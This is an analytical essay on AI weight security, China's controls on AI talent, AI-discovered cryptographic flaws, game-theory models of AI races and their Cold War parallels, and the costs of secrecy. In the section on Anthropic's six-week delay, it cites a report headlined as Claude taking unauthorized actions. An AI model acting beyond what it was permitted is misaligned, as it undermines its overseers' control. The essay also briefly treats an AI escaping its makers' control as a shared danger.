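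SL5 is meant to stop attackers who can spend a thousand times as much as those SL3 is meant to stop. In 2024, the RAND researchers thought that no company could yet reach SL5, and that getting there would take years and require help from national security agencies.

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied security at both companies, said on the record that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3" (Free Press Journal, 2026).

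Neither company directly disputed the rating. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to Proto Thema. Anthropic said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights, but that stopping advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation between industry and government.

Anthropic had already admitted much of this. In its August risk report, it said its security was not enough to stop sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading AI developer had reached the level required. A company's admission against its own interest is stronger evidence than an anonymous leak, so the Financial Times's account is probably about right for Anthropic, though there is less evidence about OpenAI.

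A state has good reason to attack a developer at SL3. Suppose an operation costs $10 million, the most RAND assumes for an SL4 attacker, and has a 5 per cent chance of obtaining the weights. The operation is worth trying if the weights are worth more than $200 million to the state. That is much less than the billions of dollars developers spend on the chips, staff and experiments behind their best models.

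The rival also needs to steal from only one developer. Suppose four American developers have models of similar quality, and each year the rival has a 40 per cent chance of stealing the least secure developer's model and a 5 per cent chance of stealing each of the other three. If the chances are independent, the rival has a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one model in a year. Making the three safer developers completely secure would lower this only to 40 per cent, while reducing the risk at the least secure developer to 5 per cent would lower it to 19 per cent.

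But each developer decides for itself how much to spend on security, and much of the harm from a theft would fall on the rest of the country. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen said the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, check their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information, though these steps could slow their research.

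Even if a developer reached SL5, others could copy much of its model's ability through distillation, because RAND's scale measures only how well the developer protects the weights.

### What China tries to keep at home

Beijing also tries to stop its AI knowledge from leaving the country. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information about China's progress. Those who went anyway had to report their plans in advance and brief officials when they returned. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

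China also requires licences to export certain technologies. In 2020, it extended the rules to algorithms that recommend content to users, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of the video app TikTok. In January 2026, the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, which makes AI agents, complied with China's export rules. Manus's Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore. By investigating the sale, Beijing signalled that moving a company's headquarters abroad doesn't necessarily put its technology beyond Chinese control.

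These controls are compatible with letting Chinese companies give away the weights of their best models, because a downloaded model doesn't include its training data, the record of failed experiments or the people who will build the next one. Keeping researchers at home protects all of these while the released models win users abroad. The controls also make it harder for Americans to learn how advanced China's unreleased work is.

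### A discovery that is dangerous to share

A leaked method for breaking encryption could do harm immediately if the people who obtain it can use it against systems already in use. AI developers began finding weaknesses in encryption in 2026, and at first they published them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks, neither of which affected any system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other targeted a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher.

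On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two newer encryption standards. Sabin reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (2026) that independent cryptographers concluded the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks that were already impractical. Publishing it therefore helped researchers look for better standards without giving thieves a usable tool.

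On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director warned that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). An American official said this was a different discovery from the one Anthropic had just published (Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). The NSA told operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which uses newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It did not say which existing methods were weak.

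OpenAI and Anthropic came forward three days later with a joint statement, which both published (Anthropic, 2026), saying that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but did not affect the American government's post-quantum standards. Ollie Whitehouse, technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies would not publish their methods. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027. An executive order from June gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to finish.

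The hurry makes sense because a rival can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The NSA said that adversaries were already doing this. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for the danger. Let x be how many years a message must stay secret, y how many years the move to new encryption will take, and z how many years a rival needs before it can break the old kind. Some messages are at risk if

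x + y > z

Suppose messages must stay secret for five years and switching to new encryption takes two. If the rival needs ten years to break the old encryption, even the last message sent with it is safe. If a leak gives the rival a working method after four years, the rival can read many of the messages it has stored while they still need to be secret, and upgrading later can't protect them.

Warning the public also lets every rival know that a flaw exists and that an AI model can find it, which may persuade them to look for it. But without a warning, banks, companies and government agencies would have had less reason to hurry. Announcing the danger while withholding the method is a reasonable compromise if the companies can keep the method secret. Their reported security ratings make that doubtful, and a description of a mathematical attack may take up far less space than a model's weights.

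The NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appear to be continuing. They said that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two teams found the weaknesses separately, which supports this claim. A pause would have limited what a thief could steal from the companies, but also given defenders less warning of further flaws.

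The companies also pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". A Chinese developer that found the same weaknesses would have a strong reason to keep quiet, and the US government might not find out until it was too late to protect the messages already copied.

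## How beliefs about a rival's progress change the danger

The models from RAND and KU Leuven assume that each government knows how far ahead or behind it is. In practice, neither Washington nor Beijing can see the other country's unreleased AI systems, so each has to choose its pace partly by guessing.

Knowing how far a rival has got can calm an AI race or make it more dangerous. Governments that know little tend to plan for the worst, so information can reassure them, and a government that learns it is far ahead can take its time. But one that learns its rival is level with it has a strong reason to hurry.

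### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between zero and a fixed maximum. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

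A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team rates a rival's success than its own. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two states have capabilities between 0 and 1.5, and neither knows anything about the other's capability or even its own. This is less strange than it sounds, because a developer may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. Both states then choose the same level of safety. If one of them cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it already had an even chance of winning, and if it does win, the cut adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster. The benefit and the cost balance at

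s = 1.5 / 2e

With e = 1, both states choose a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. With e = 0.5, the formula gives more than 1, so both choose complete safety.

Now suppose each state learns its own capability but not its rival's. Its best choice becomes

s = c / (1 + e)

With e = 1, a state with the maximum capability of 1.5 still chooses a safety level of 0.75, but a state with a capability of 0.3 chooses only 0.15. The weaker state takes more risk because its shortcuts can cause a disaster only if it wins, which it probably won't. The more capable state wins. Its capability averages 1, so its safety level averages 0.5. The chance of disaster is therefore 50 per cent, twice as high as when neither state knew anything.

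If everything is public, the leader chooses the highest level of safety that won't tempt the follower to overtake it. That level is the gap in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. For example, with a gap of 0.25 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, and the follower values the leader's project at 0.25. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.25, and winning would then also be worth only 0.25, so it has no reason to try.

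The formulas give these chances of disaster for two states:

| Range of capability | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only itself | Everything is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 0 to 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0 to 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Total ignorance is always safest. In the second row, where enmity is moderate, openness is slightly safer than private knowledge until the maximum capability exceeds about 1.67. A wider range of capabilities makes capability matter more relative to shortcuts, which lowers the danger whatever the states know, but lowers it more when knowledge is private. With private knowledge, a disaster is likely only if both states happen to be weak, whereas with public knowledge it is likely whenever the two are close in capability, which happens more often.

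Extra competitors usually add to the danger. With five states instead of two, a range of 0 to 1.5 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent if nobody knows anything and 75 per cent in the other two cases.

### When luck can beat a lead

In the 2013 model, the state with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the other state a chance too. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

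1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where exp is the exponential function. This is a logistic contest success function, and m is its decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 5 and 98 per cent if m is 20.

When luck matters, a shortcut buys less. Two states that know they are equally capable each choose

s = 2 / (m × e)

up to the maximum of 1. With e = 1, they choose complete safety if m is 2, half of that if m is 4, and a fifth if m is 10.

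Solving the same equations for unequal states gives the chance of disaster when capabilities are public and e = 1:

| Gap in capability | m = 4 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 58% |
| 1 | 15% | 18% |

Public knowledge of each state's progress therefore reduces the danger when the states are far apart and increases it when they are level. The difference in danger between these cases is greatest when small advantages decide the race.

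Emery-Xu and colleagues compared public with private knowledge for capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. Public knowledge was more dangerous when m, which falls as luck becomes more important, was above 6, and safer when it was below. As luck becomes more important, evenly matched rivals who can see each other's progress quickly become more careful, because each shortcut improves their chances much less. A state that can't see its rival's progress responds more slowly, because it already expected a gap between them. Public knowledge can also add little danger. For the same capabilities and enmity, the formulas for a race without luck give a 49 per cent chance of disaster with either kind of knowledge.

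A wide gap may not make a very hostile follower more cautious. In the table, safety rises with the gap because the leader becomes more careful, even though the follower becomes less careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, found that a follower waits until it catches up before using a dangerous technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable. A hostile and capable follower that learns how far behind it is may risk using the technology before it catches up.

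Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help, and scientists still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments thought they could build a bomb soon. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race had become more decisive and that the United States then became more willing to sacrifice safety for speed. They recommend openness early in a race, when progress is uncertain, and think private knowledge is safer near the end.

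This advice is hard to apply to AI because it isn't clear which stage the race has reached. Developers can predict fairly well that more computing power will produce a better model, which suggests high decisiveness, but not which experiment, if any, would produce superintelligence, which suggests low decisiveness. A government's belief about m matters as much as the true value of m, so confident claims that victory is near can make the race more dangerous even if they are wrong.

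### Assumptions behind the numbers

Both models assume that a disaster hurts every state equally. If it hurt only the state that caused it, both sides would fear losing less and take more care. The assumption seems reasonable for an AI that escaped its makers' control, since it could do damage in many countries. It fits less well for a faulty AI system used only by one country's army.

They also assume that every extra unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. The first precautions may slow development only a little, and some testing makes an AI more useful as well as safer. States would then have less reason to cut corners than the percentages indicate.

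The basic models count only the winner's safety, but the loser may also run dangerous tests during the race. If each state's precautions count for half of total safety and neither state has any information about progress, the chance of disaster in the first example rises from 25 to 62.5 per cent, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care. A state also takes less care when it expects its rival to be reckless, because it then has more to lose if the rival wins.

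In these models, a state's information is always correct, but real governments make mistakes. Suppose luck plays no part, e = 1, and the leader is ahead by 1, which is enough to let it choose complete safety. If it wrongly believes that its lead is only 0.2, it cuts its safety to 0.2 and creates an unnecessary 80 per cent chance of disaster.

Now suppose the lead is 0.2 but the leader thinks it is 1. The leader chooses complete safety, and a rival that notices can win with a safety of just under 0.8. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster is only about 20 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if it had known the truth. Overestimating a rival's progress endangers everyone, but a government that thinks only of its own position will be more afraid of underestimating it, because that error mostly hurts the state that makes it.

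### Sputnik and a lead that everyone could see

Before October 1957, the United States and the Soviet Union each knew the other was working on a satellite. The Americans underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower did not make speed a priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October, Eisenhower began to speed up the delayed American programme. An American launch failed in December, and another succeeded in January 1958.

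Emery-Xu and colleagues treat Sputnik as a case in which public knowledge started a race between close rivals. The United States did much more than launch its own satellite. According to the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the Soviet successes of 1957 led to new financial aid for students and new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Between 1964 and 1966, NASA received over 4 per cent of the federal budget.

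Sputnik is an imperfect test of the theory because it also revealed a military threat. In August 1957, the Soviet Union had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to America, and used the same type of rocket for its space launches. Some of the American response would have been sensible even if nobody had cared about being first in space.

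Emery-Xu and colleagues offer South Africa as a contrasting case. It built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own. But its neighbours had little ability to join a nuclear race, so there might not have been one even if South Africa had announced its first bomb.

### The missile gap

Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, but not how many such rockets were ready to fire at the United States. Many Americans still came to believe that their country was falling far behind, and they called the supposed Soviet advantage the missile gap.

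Soviet leaders encouraged the belief that their country was pulling ahead in missiles. Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and in February 1959 he announced that mass production of ICBMs was under way. That year the American defence secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), compares the American forecasts of early 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis showed the Soviet Union had.

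| Date | Forecast of the intelligence agencies | Forecast of the Air Force | Actual Soviet launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

The analysts had some evidence that the Soviet programme was modest. In November 1958 a panel of missile experts expected the Soviet Union to have made 30 to 40 test flights by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, there had been only 25, and the panel concluded that Moscow was not running a crash programme. In spring 1960, analysts from several agencies reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the known test range. CIA analysts also estimated that a large missile force would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide.

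The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence. American spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, so nobody could prove the Air Force wrong. In a joint estimate of August 1960, the agencies disagreed about how many launchers the Soviets would have in mid-1963. The Director of Central Intelligence forecast 400, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200, while the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Defense Secretary's office expected between 400 and 700. In the same estimate, which appears in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies acknowledged that nobody had positively identified any operational launch site away from the test range. The Army's intelligence chief objected that the lack of signs was itself evidence, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

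Part of the disagreement was about money. CIA historians note that the most exaggerated figures came from the Air Force, which stood to receive a larger budget if the Soviet missile force was large. Opposition politicians also used leaked estimates to attack Eisenhower's defence policy. But self-interest explains only part of the error, because even the Army and Navy forecast too many launchers in 1960, and the other agencies had assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile it kept testing.

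That missile was a poor weapon. Its very cold fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, and it needed enormous supporting facilities. Moscow deployed only a few and waited for a better model. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that Soviet leaders went slowly because they knew they were ahead. Parkinson and Potter give a simpler explanation, that the Soviet Union had been first to test a missile but had not yet built one worth producing in large numbers.

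Satellites eventually settled the argument. In August 1960, the first successful American spy satellite took more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 spy-plane flights had. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September, the agencies cut their estimate of existing Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 and correctly forecast 75 to 125 by mid-1963 (reprinted in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The Air Force still put these figures at about 50 and 250.

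By then the United States had about 40 ICBMs to the Soviet Union's four. Yet it had more than 1,000 by 1965, so nearly all of the build-up came after it had learned that the gap was in its favour. The correction gave officials a better basis for deciding which weapons to buy, but they already had several large programmes under way.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing its strength. Khrushchev had good reason not to, because he was threatening the West over Berlin and doing so would have exposed his weakness. A state that is behind often has the most to hide, so its rival can't rely on it to correct an overestimate of its strength.

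Governments can detect a rival's large programme more easily than a small one. By September 1961, American intelligence had good coverage of more than half of the areas where Soviet ICBM sites were most likely. With half of the territory covered, the chance of missing all of ten randomly scattered sites would have been less than one in a thousand, but if there had been only one site, the chance of missing it would have been one in two. Photographs could therefore rule out a huge missile force long before they could rule out a small one. Similarly, American intelligence would be much more likely to notice a Chinese AI programme that needed dozens of giant data centres than one that depended on a new training method.

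American forecasts overestimated Soviet missile forces during the missile gap, but later in the 1960s they tended to underestimate them. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* attributes the later error to analysts not expecting Moscow to sacrifice so much to match or exceed the American force. The missile gap is therefore not evidence that governments should always assume a rival is weak.

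### What is China racing for?

In January 1960 the new US defence secretary, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap. He explained that analysts now estimated what Moscow intended to build, not what it could build. Senators were suspicious of the new method because a government's intentions are harder to observe than its factories. The same problem arises with China and AI. Anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release, and analysts can estimate how many chips those companies have. It is much harder to tell whether Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States or mainly wants to spread useful AI through its economy.

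Some evidence points to a race for the most advanced AI. Beijing wants to lead the world in AI innovation by 2030, has called for a nationwide mobilisation and has told leading researchers to stay away from the United States. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said the company's goal is artificial general intelligence, and Alibaba describes its investment plans as steps towards superintelligence. In November 2024, the commission that advises the US Congress on China was worried enough to recommend an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Jacob Helberg, one of its members, told Reuters that China was racing towards artificial general intelligence.

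Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more careful version of this argument in 2024. He predicted that the Chinese government would make an all-out effort once it understood how powerful AI could become. Evidence that it has not yet done so can't refute this forecast.

Official Chinese documents focus far more on using AI than on superintelligence. In its August 2025 "AI Plus" plan, the State Council set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices in key areas by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 mentions general AI only in passing. The German Marshall Fund concluded that Beijing puts broad use of AI ahead of frontier development, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Americans invented most of the story that China is racing.

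Beijing's actions are stronger evidence of its goals than its documents, because a government could leave a secret goal out of a published plan. In January 2026 it told its AI companies to hold off buying Nvidia's H200 chips, even though they were short of computing power. A government racing towards superintelligence would probably have let them buy every good chip they could get. Beijing also allows its leading developers to give away the weights of their best models, which makes little sense if it expects one of those models to bring a decisive advantage over other states.

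Some Chinese companies probably want to build superintelligence, while the state mainly wants self-reliance and economic growth. Both aims require the same chips, power stations and engineers, so a Chinese programme to spread AI could look to Washington like preparation for a sprint to superintelligence, and it would make such a sprint easier.

Beijing's priorities could also change. It may emphasise practical uses of AI only because China has too few chips to compete at the frontier. The Soviet Union had few ICBMs in 1961 because of one missile's faults, and Penkovskiy warned that it would eventually have many. China might likewise push rapidly towards the frontier once its own factories could supply enough chips.

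In RAND's example with a shared danger of 20, two cautious countries each get 70 and two racing countries each get 50. If only one races, it gets 62 and its cautious rival gets 38. The United States therefore loses 12 if it holds back while China races, since it gets 38 instead of the 50 it would have had by racing too. If it races while China holds back, it loses only 8, since it gets 62 instead of 70. On these figures, underestimating China's ambition looks like the worse mistake.

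But China would probably respond to an American sprint with one of its own, leaving both countries with 50. The false alarm would then leave the United States 20 worse off. The 60 per cent confidence required for restraint in RAND's example does not account for that response. If the United States expects China to respond, restraint requires only 37.5 per cent confidence that China is holding back. That figure would rise to 67 per cent if second place were worth −100 instead of 40.

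If the United States missed the start of a Chinese sprint, it might still have time to respond. It is several months ahead and has far more chips, so it could speed up if it saw signs of a sprint, such as a huge concentration of chips in one project or several leading companies suddenly ending open releases at the same time. A false alarm would be harder to correct, because by then China might have started a programme in response and would have little reason to believe that Washington had changed its mind.

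Chinese leaders have to make the same judgement about the United States, with less reason for doubt. The White House says it wants global dominance in AI, and leading American companies say they are trying to build superintelligence. It would be hard to persuade Chinese leaders that the United States is mainly interested in everyday uses of AI, such as office software.

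## What secrecy costs the state that imposes it

A developer that hides its research from spies usually has to hide much of it from its own staff too. Researchers who can't see a colleague's results may repeat a failed experiment, and those on an isolated network may wait days for software they could download in minutes. This slows research and shrinks the developer's lead, so a government that wants tighter security has to decide how much of the lead to give up to protect the rest.

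### When a slowdown pays for itself

Let X and Y again be the research of a state and its rival, and s the share of the state's results that leaks. If nothing leaks back, the state's lead is

(1 − s)X − Y

Better security cuts the leak to a smaller share, z, but slows the state's own research by a share d. The lead becomes

(1 − z)(1 − d)X − Y

The security is worth having, if the size of the lead is all that matters, as long as

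d < (s − z) / (1 − z)

Suppose a state produces 100 units of research, its rival produces 40, and half of the state's research leaks to the rival. The rival can use 40 + 50 = 90 units, so the state leads by 10. If new secrecy rules slow the state's research by 10 per cent and cut the leak to 40 per cent, the state has 90 units, the rival has 40 + 36 = 76, and the lead grows to 14. With the leak at 40 per cent, the rules could slow the state's research by almost 17 per cent before the lead fell below the original 10 units.

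The same 10 per cent slowdown is a mistake if the rules barely reduce the leak. A rival that learns mainly from published papers and from a model's answers loses little when the developer tightens security at its offices. If the leak falls only to 0.47, the rival can use 82.3 units against the state's 90, and the lead shrinks to 7.7. Any slowdown above about 6 per cent would then be too much.

A government may also want AI for its hospitals and businesses, regardless of what its rival has. In the first example, secrecy gives it a bigger lead but 10 per cent less research, so it should accept a smaller slowdown than the formula allows. If it fears an accident more than being late, it may not mind the slowdown at all, since the rival also has less to work with.

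### Eleven thousand secret inventions

The best measurements of what a state loses through secrecy come from American patents in the Second World War. In July 1940, Congress allowed the patent office to order applicants to keep their inventions secret if publication might harm national defence. By the end of the war, the office had done so for about 11,200 applications, roughly one in 25, in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. An inventor who broke the order risked a $10,000 fine, two years in prison and the loss of the patent, and had no way to appeal.

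Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied what happened to these inventions and the firms behind them. Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret and ordinary patents would mislead. Gross instead made use of the government's lifting of nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945. A secret application from 1940 or 1941 waited about two and a half years longer for its patent than an ordinary one, while a secret application from 1945 waited hardly any longer. He compared how often later patents cited each group with how often they cited ordinary patents of the same year and type.

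Among firms outside the government's wartime research programme, later patents were nearly 15 per cent more likely to cite a secret invention from 1945 than one from 1940. The difference came from patents filed three or four years after the secret ones, and then faded. Gross concludes that long secrecy prevented a generation of follow-up inventions but did not make people forget the ideas for good. The effect appeared only in citations by other inventors. Firms kept citing their own secret work as usual, as one would expect if the cause was that outsiders could not read it.

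Firms that received many of the orders in a field were also more likely to stop patenting there, and the change lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government research contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, although Gross thinks the pattern among small firms points to less research. Secrecy also held back products. Du Pont's catalogues for 1944 and 1946 contained almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents, but about a tenth of those from ordinary patents.

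The policy did keep the inventions out of public view. New technical words from secret patents stayed uncommon in other patents and in books during the war, and their use jumped in 1945. But the word counts don't measure how much foreign governments learned, because spies don't publish what they steal.

Gross found no measurable loss of later citations for firms that did research under government contract. This may be because these firms could ask permission to show a secret invention to suppliers and others they trusted. If so, a government could limit the harm from secrecy in AI by letting vetted companies share certain results with one another, though each company that joined would give spies another target.

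AI developers rely less on patents than Du Pont did, and their field moves faster. A delay of two and a half years would now span several generations of models.

### Divided knowledge in the Manhattan Project

Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most of them stayed secret after 1945. Secrecy also caused problems inside the project's laboratories. General Groves insisted on compartmentalisation, a rule under which each person learned only what the job required.

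Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, described how secrecy affected a group of technicians who ran the laboratory's calculating machines. They punched numbers into cards without knowing what the numbers were for, and took nine months to finish three problems. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, then got permission for Feynman to tell them they were helping to design a bomb. They began to work nights and invent better methods, and they finished nine problems in the next three months. Lifting the secrecy can't explain the whole ninefold increase in speed, because the group had also learned to run several problems at once. The figures also come from Feynman's recollection decades later.

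Compartmentalisation also nearly caused an accident. Workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know how little enriched uranium it takes to start a chain reaction, especially in water, which slows the neutrons and makes them more likely to split atoms. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos and found them storing it in dangerous amounts. The army at first resisted explaining the danger to the staff. Feynman had to tell the plant's managers that Los Alamos would not take responsibility for safety unless they knew the physics.

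Leo Szilard, another physicist on the project, blamed compartmentalisation for delaying the bomb. His claim can't be tested, and he may have been biased, since he quarrelled with Groves throughout the war.

Los Alamos was an exception. Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let its scientists discuss the whole problem at regular meetings, and many of them thought this openness essential to solving implosion. It also made spying easier. Klaus Fuchs could gather secrets through his ordinary work because his colleagues had good reason to share theirs with him.

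### Anthropic's six weeks

Security work can delay AI development. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model. According to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the company put off the first and largest stage of training by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security around its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. No particular incident prompted the decision, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

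The company also gave up staff time. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run models, and was moving more than 100 others. They went to alignment and monitoring as well as security, so only part of that time was given up for secrecy. The company had begun moving about 150 product engineers in April. Fortune (2026) described their new work only as security, while Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) listed the security, reliability and privacy teams.

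Some of the changes will affect everyday research. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic insights. It is also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, which removes a way in for attackers but means rebuilding tools that already work. Amodei says the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

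Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. On the earlier estimate, a stolen model narrows a six-month lead by an average of three months for half a year. A six-week delay narrows Anthropic's own lead by about a month and a half until the company makes up the time. If that takes a year, the lead shrinks by half as much as after a theft but for twice as long. On these figures, the delay would have to prevent roughly one theft to make up for the lost lead.

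The cost to the United States is probably much lower, because OpenAI and Google did not stop. The national lead shrinks only if Anthropic would otherwise have been ahead of both. Better security will also protect later models, though the country gets the full benefit only if the other developers improve their security too.

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Tech Trenches' critical newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. It also notes that the company's October filing for its stock market listing had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" to protect the weights, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Misleading investors in such a filing can bring legal penalties, so Anthropic probably did delay something. The newsletter has better grounds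 for doubting the exact length of the delay, which only the company can confirm.

The further steps needed to stop state hackers could slow research, according to Brianna Rosen. She also expects them to cost money, reports ynet, an Israeli news site. RAND's level 5 would presumably require stricter versions of the same steps. Little public evidence shows how large the slowdown would be, and developers who want to avoid new rules have a commercial reason to exaggerate it.

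A developer can rule out distillation completely only by not selling access, but then it loses income as well as time. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up a significant part of its several-month lead.

### Losing researchers

American developers have started to watch their own employees more closely. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation that found screened-off areas and turnstiles at OpenAI. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the superintelligence team's building. Anthropic has recruited people from American intelligence agencies to monitor its staff, and told investors that people using false identities had applied to work there.

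Formal government secrecy would go further, because the United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. More than a third of the top researchers working at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, about as many as in the United States. A clearance rule would exclude many of them from the most important work, including some who have no wish to help Beijing.

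Some would then go home, taking their knowledge with them. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the American government withdrew his clearance over alleged communist ties, and he decided to leave. Officials kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would become outdated, then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. His case shows that a rule against leaks can drive away the person who knows the most, though we can't tell from one case how often this would happen in AI.

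Weak vetting also does harm, as when Linwei Ding spent a year uploading Google's files. A developer can limit both this harm and the harm from secrecy by restricting access to particular files and machines and judging people individually, instead of excluding everyone from one country.

### Fewer people to find mistakes

The Oak Ridge plant was dangerous because secrecy kept the people who understood the physics from seeing the storerooms. AI developers may create a similar danger when they keep independent researchers from examining their models and training methods.

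Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with the evaluators. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. He is an outside commentator, and he also credits the companies with doing useful things. His explanation is plausible because an evaluator with an employee's access could leak as much as an employee could.

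In the RAND model of a race, c is the shared danger that haste creates. If secrecy keeps evaluators from finding a flaw, the developer's pace becomes more dangerous, so c rises. The government may not notice, because secrecy also hides the warning signs from officials. The government could reduce this problem by vetting the evaluators and having them work on the developer's premises. This would protect the secrets, but the public would be unable to check the evaluators' conclusions.

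### Why Chinese developers give their weights away

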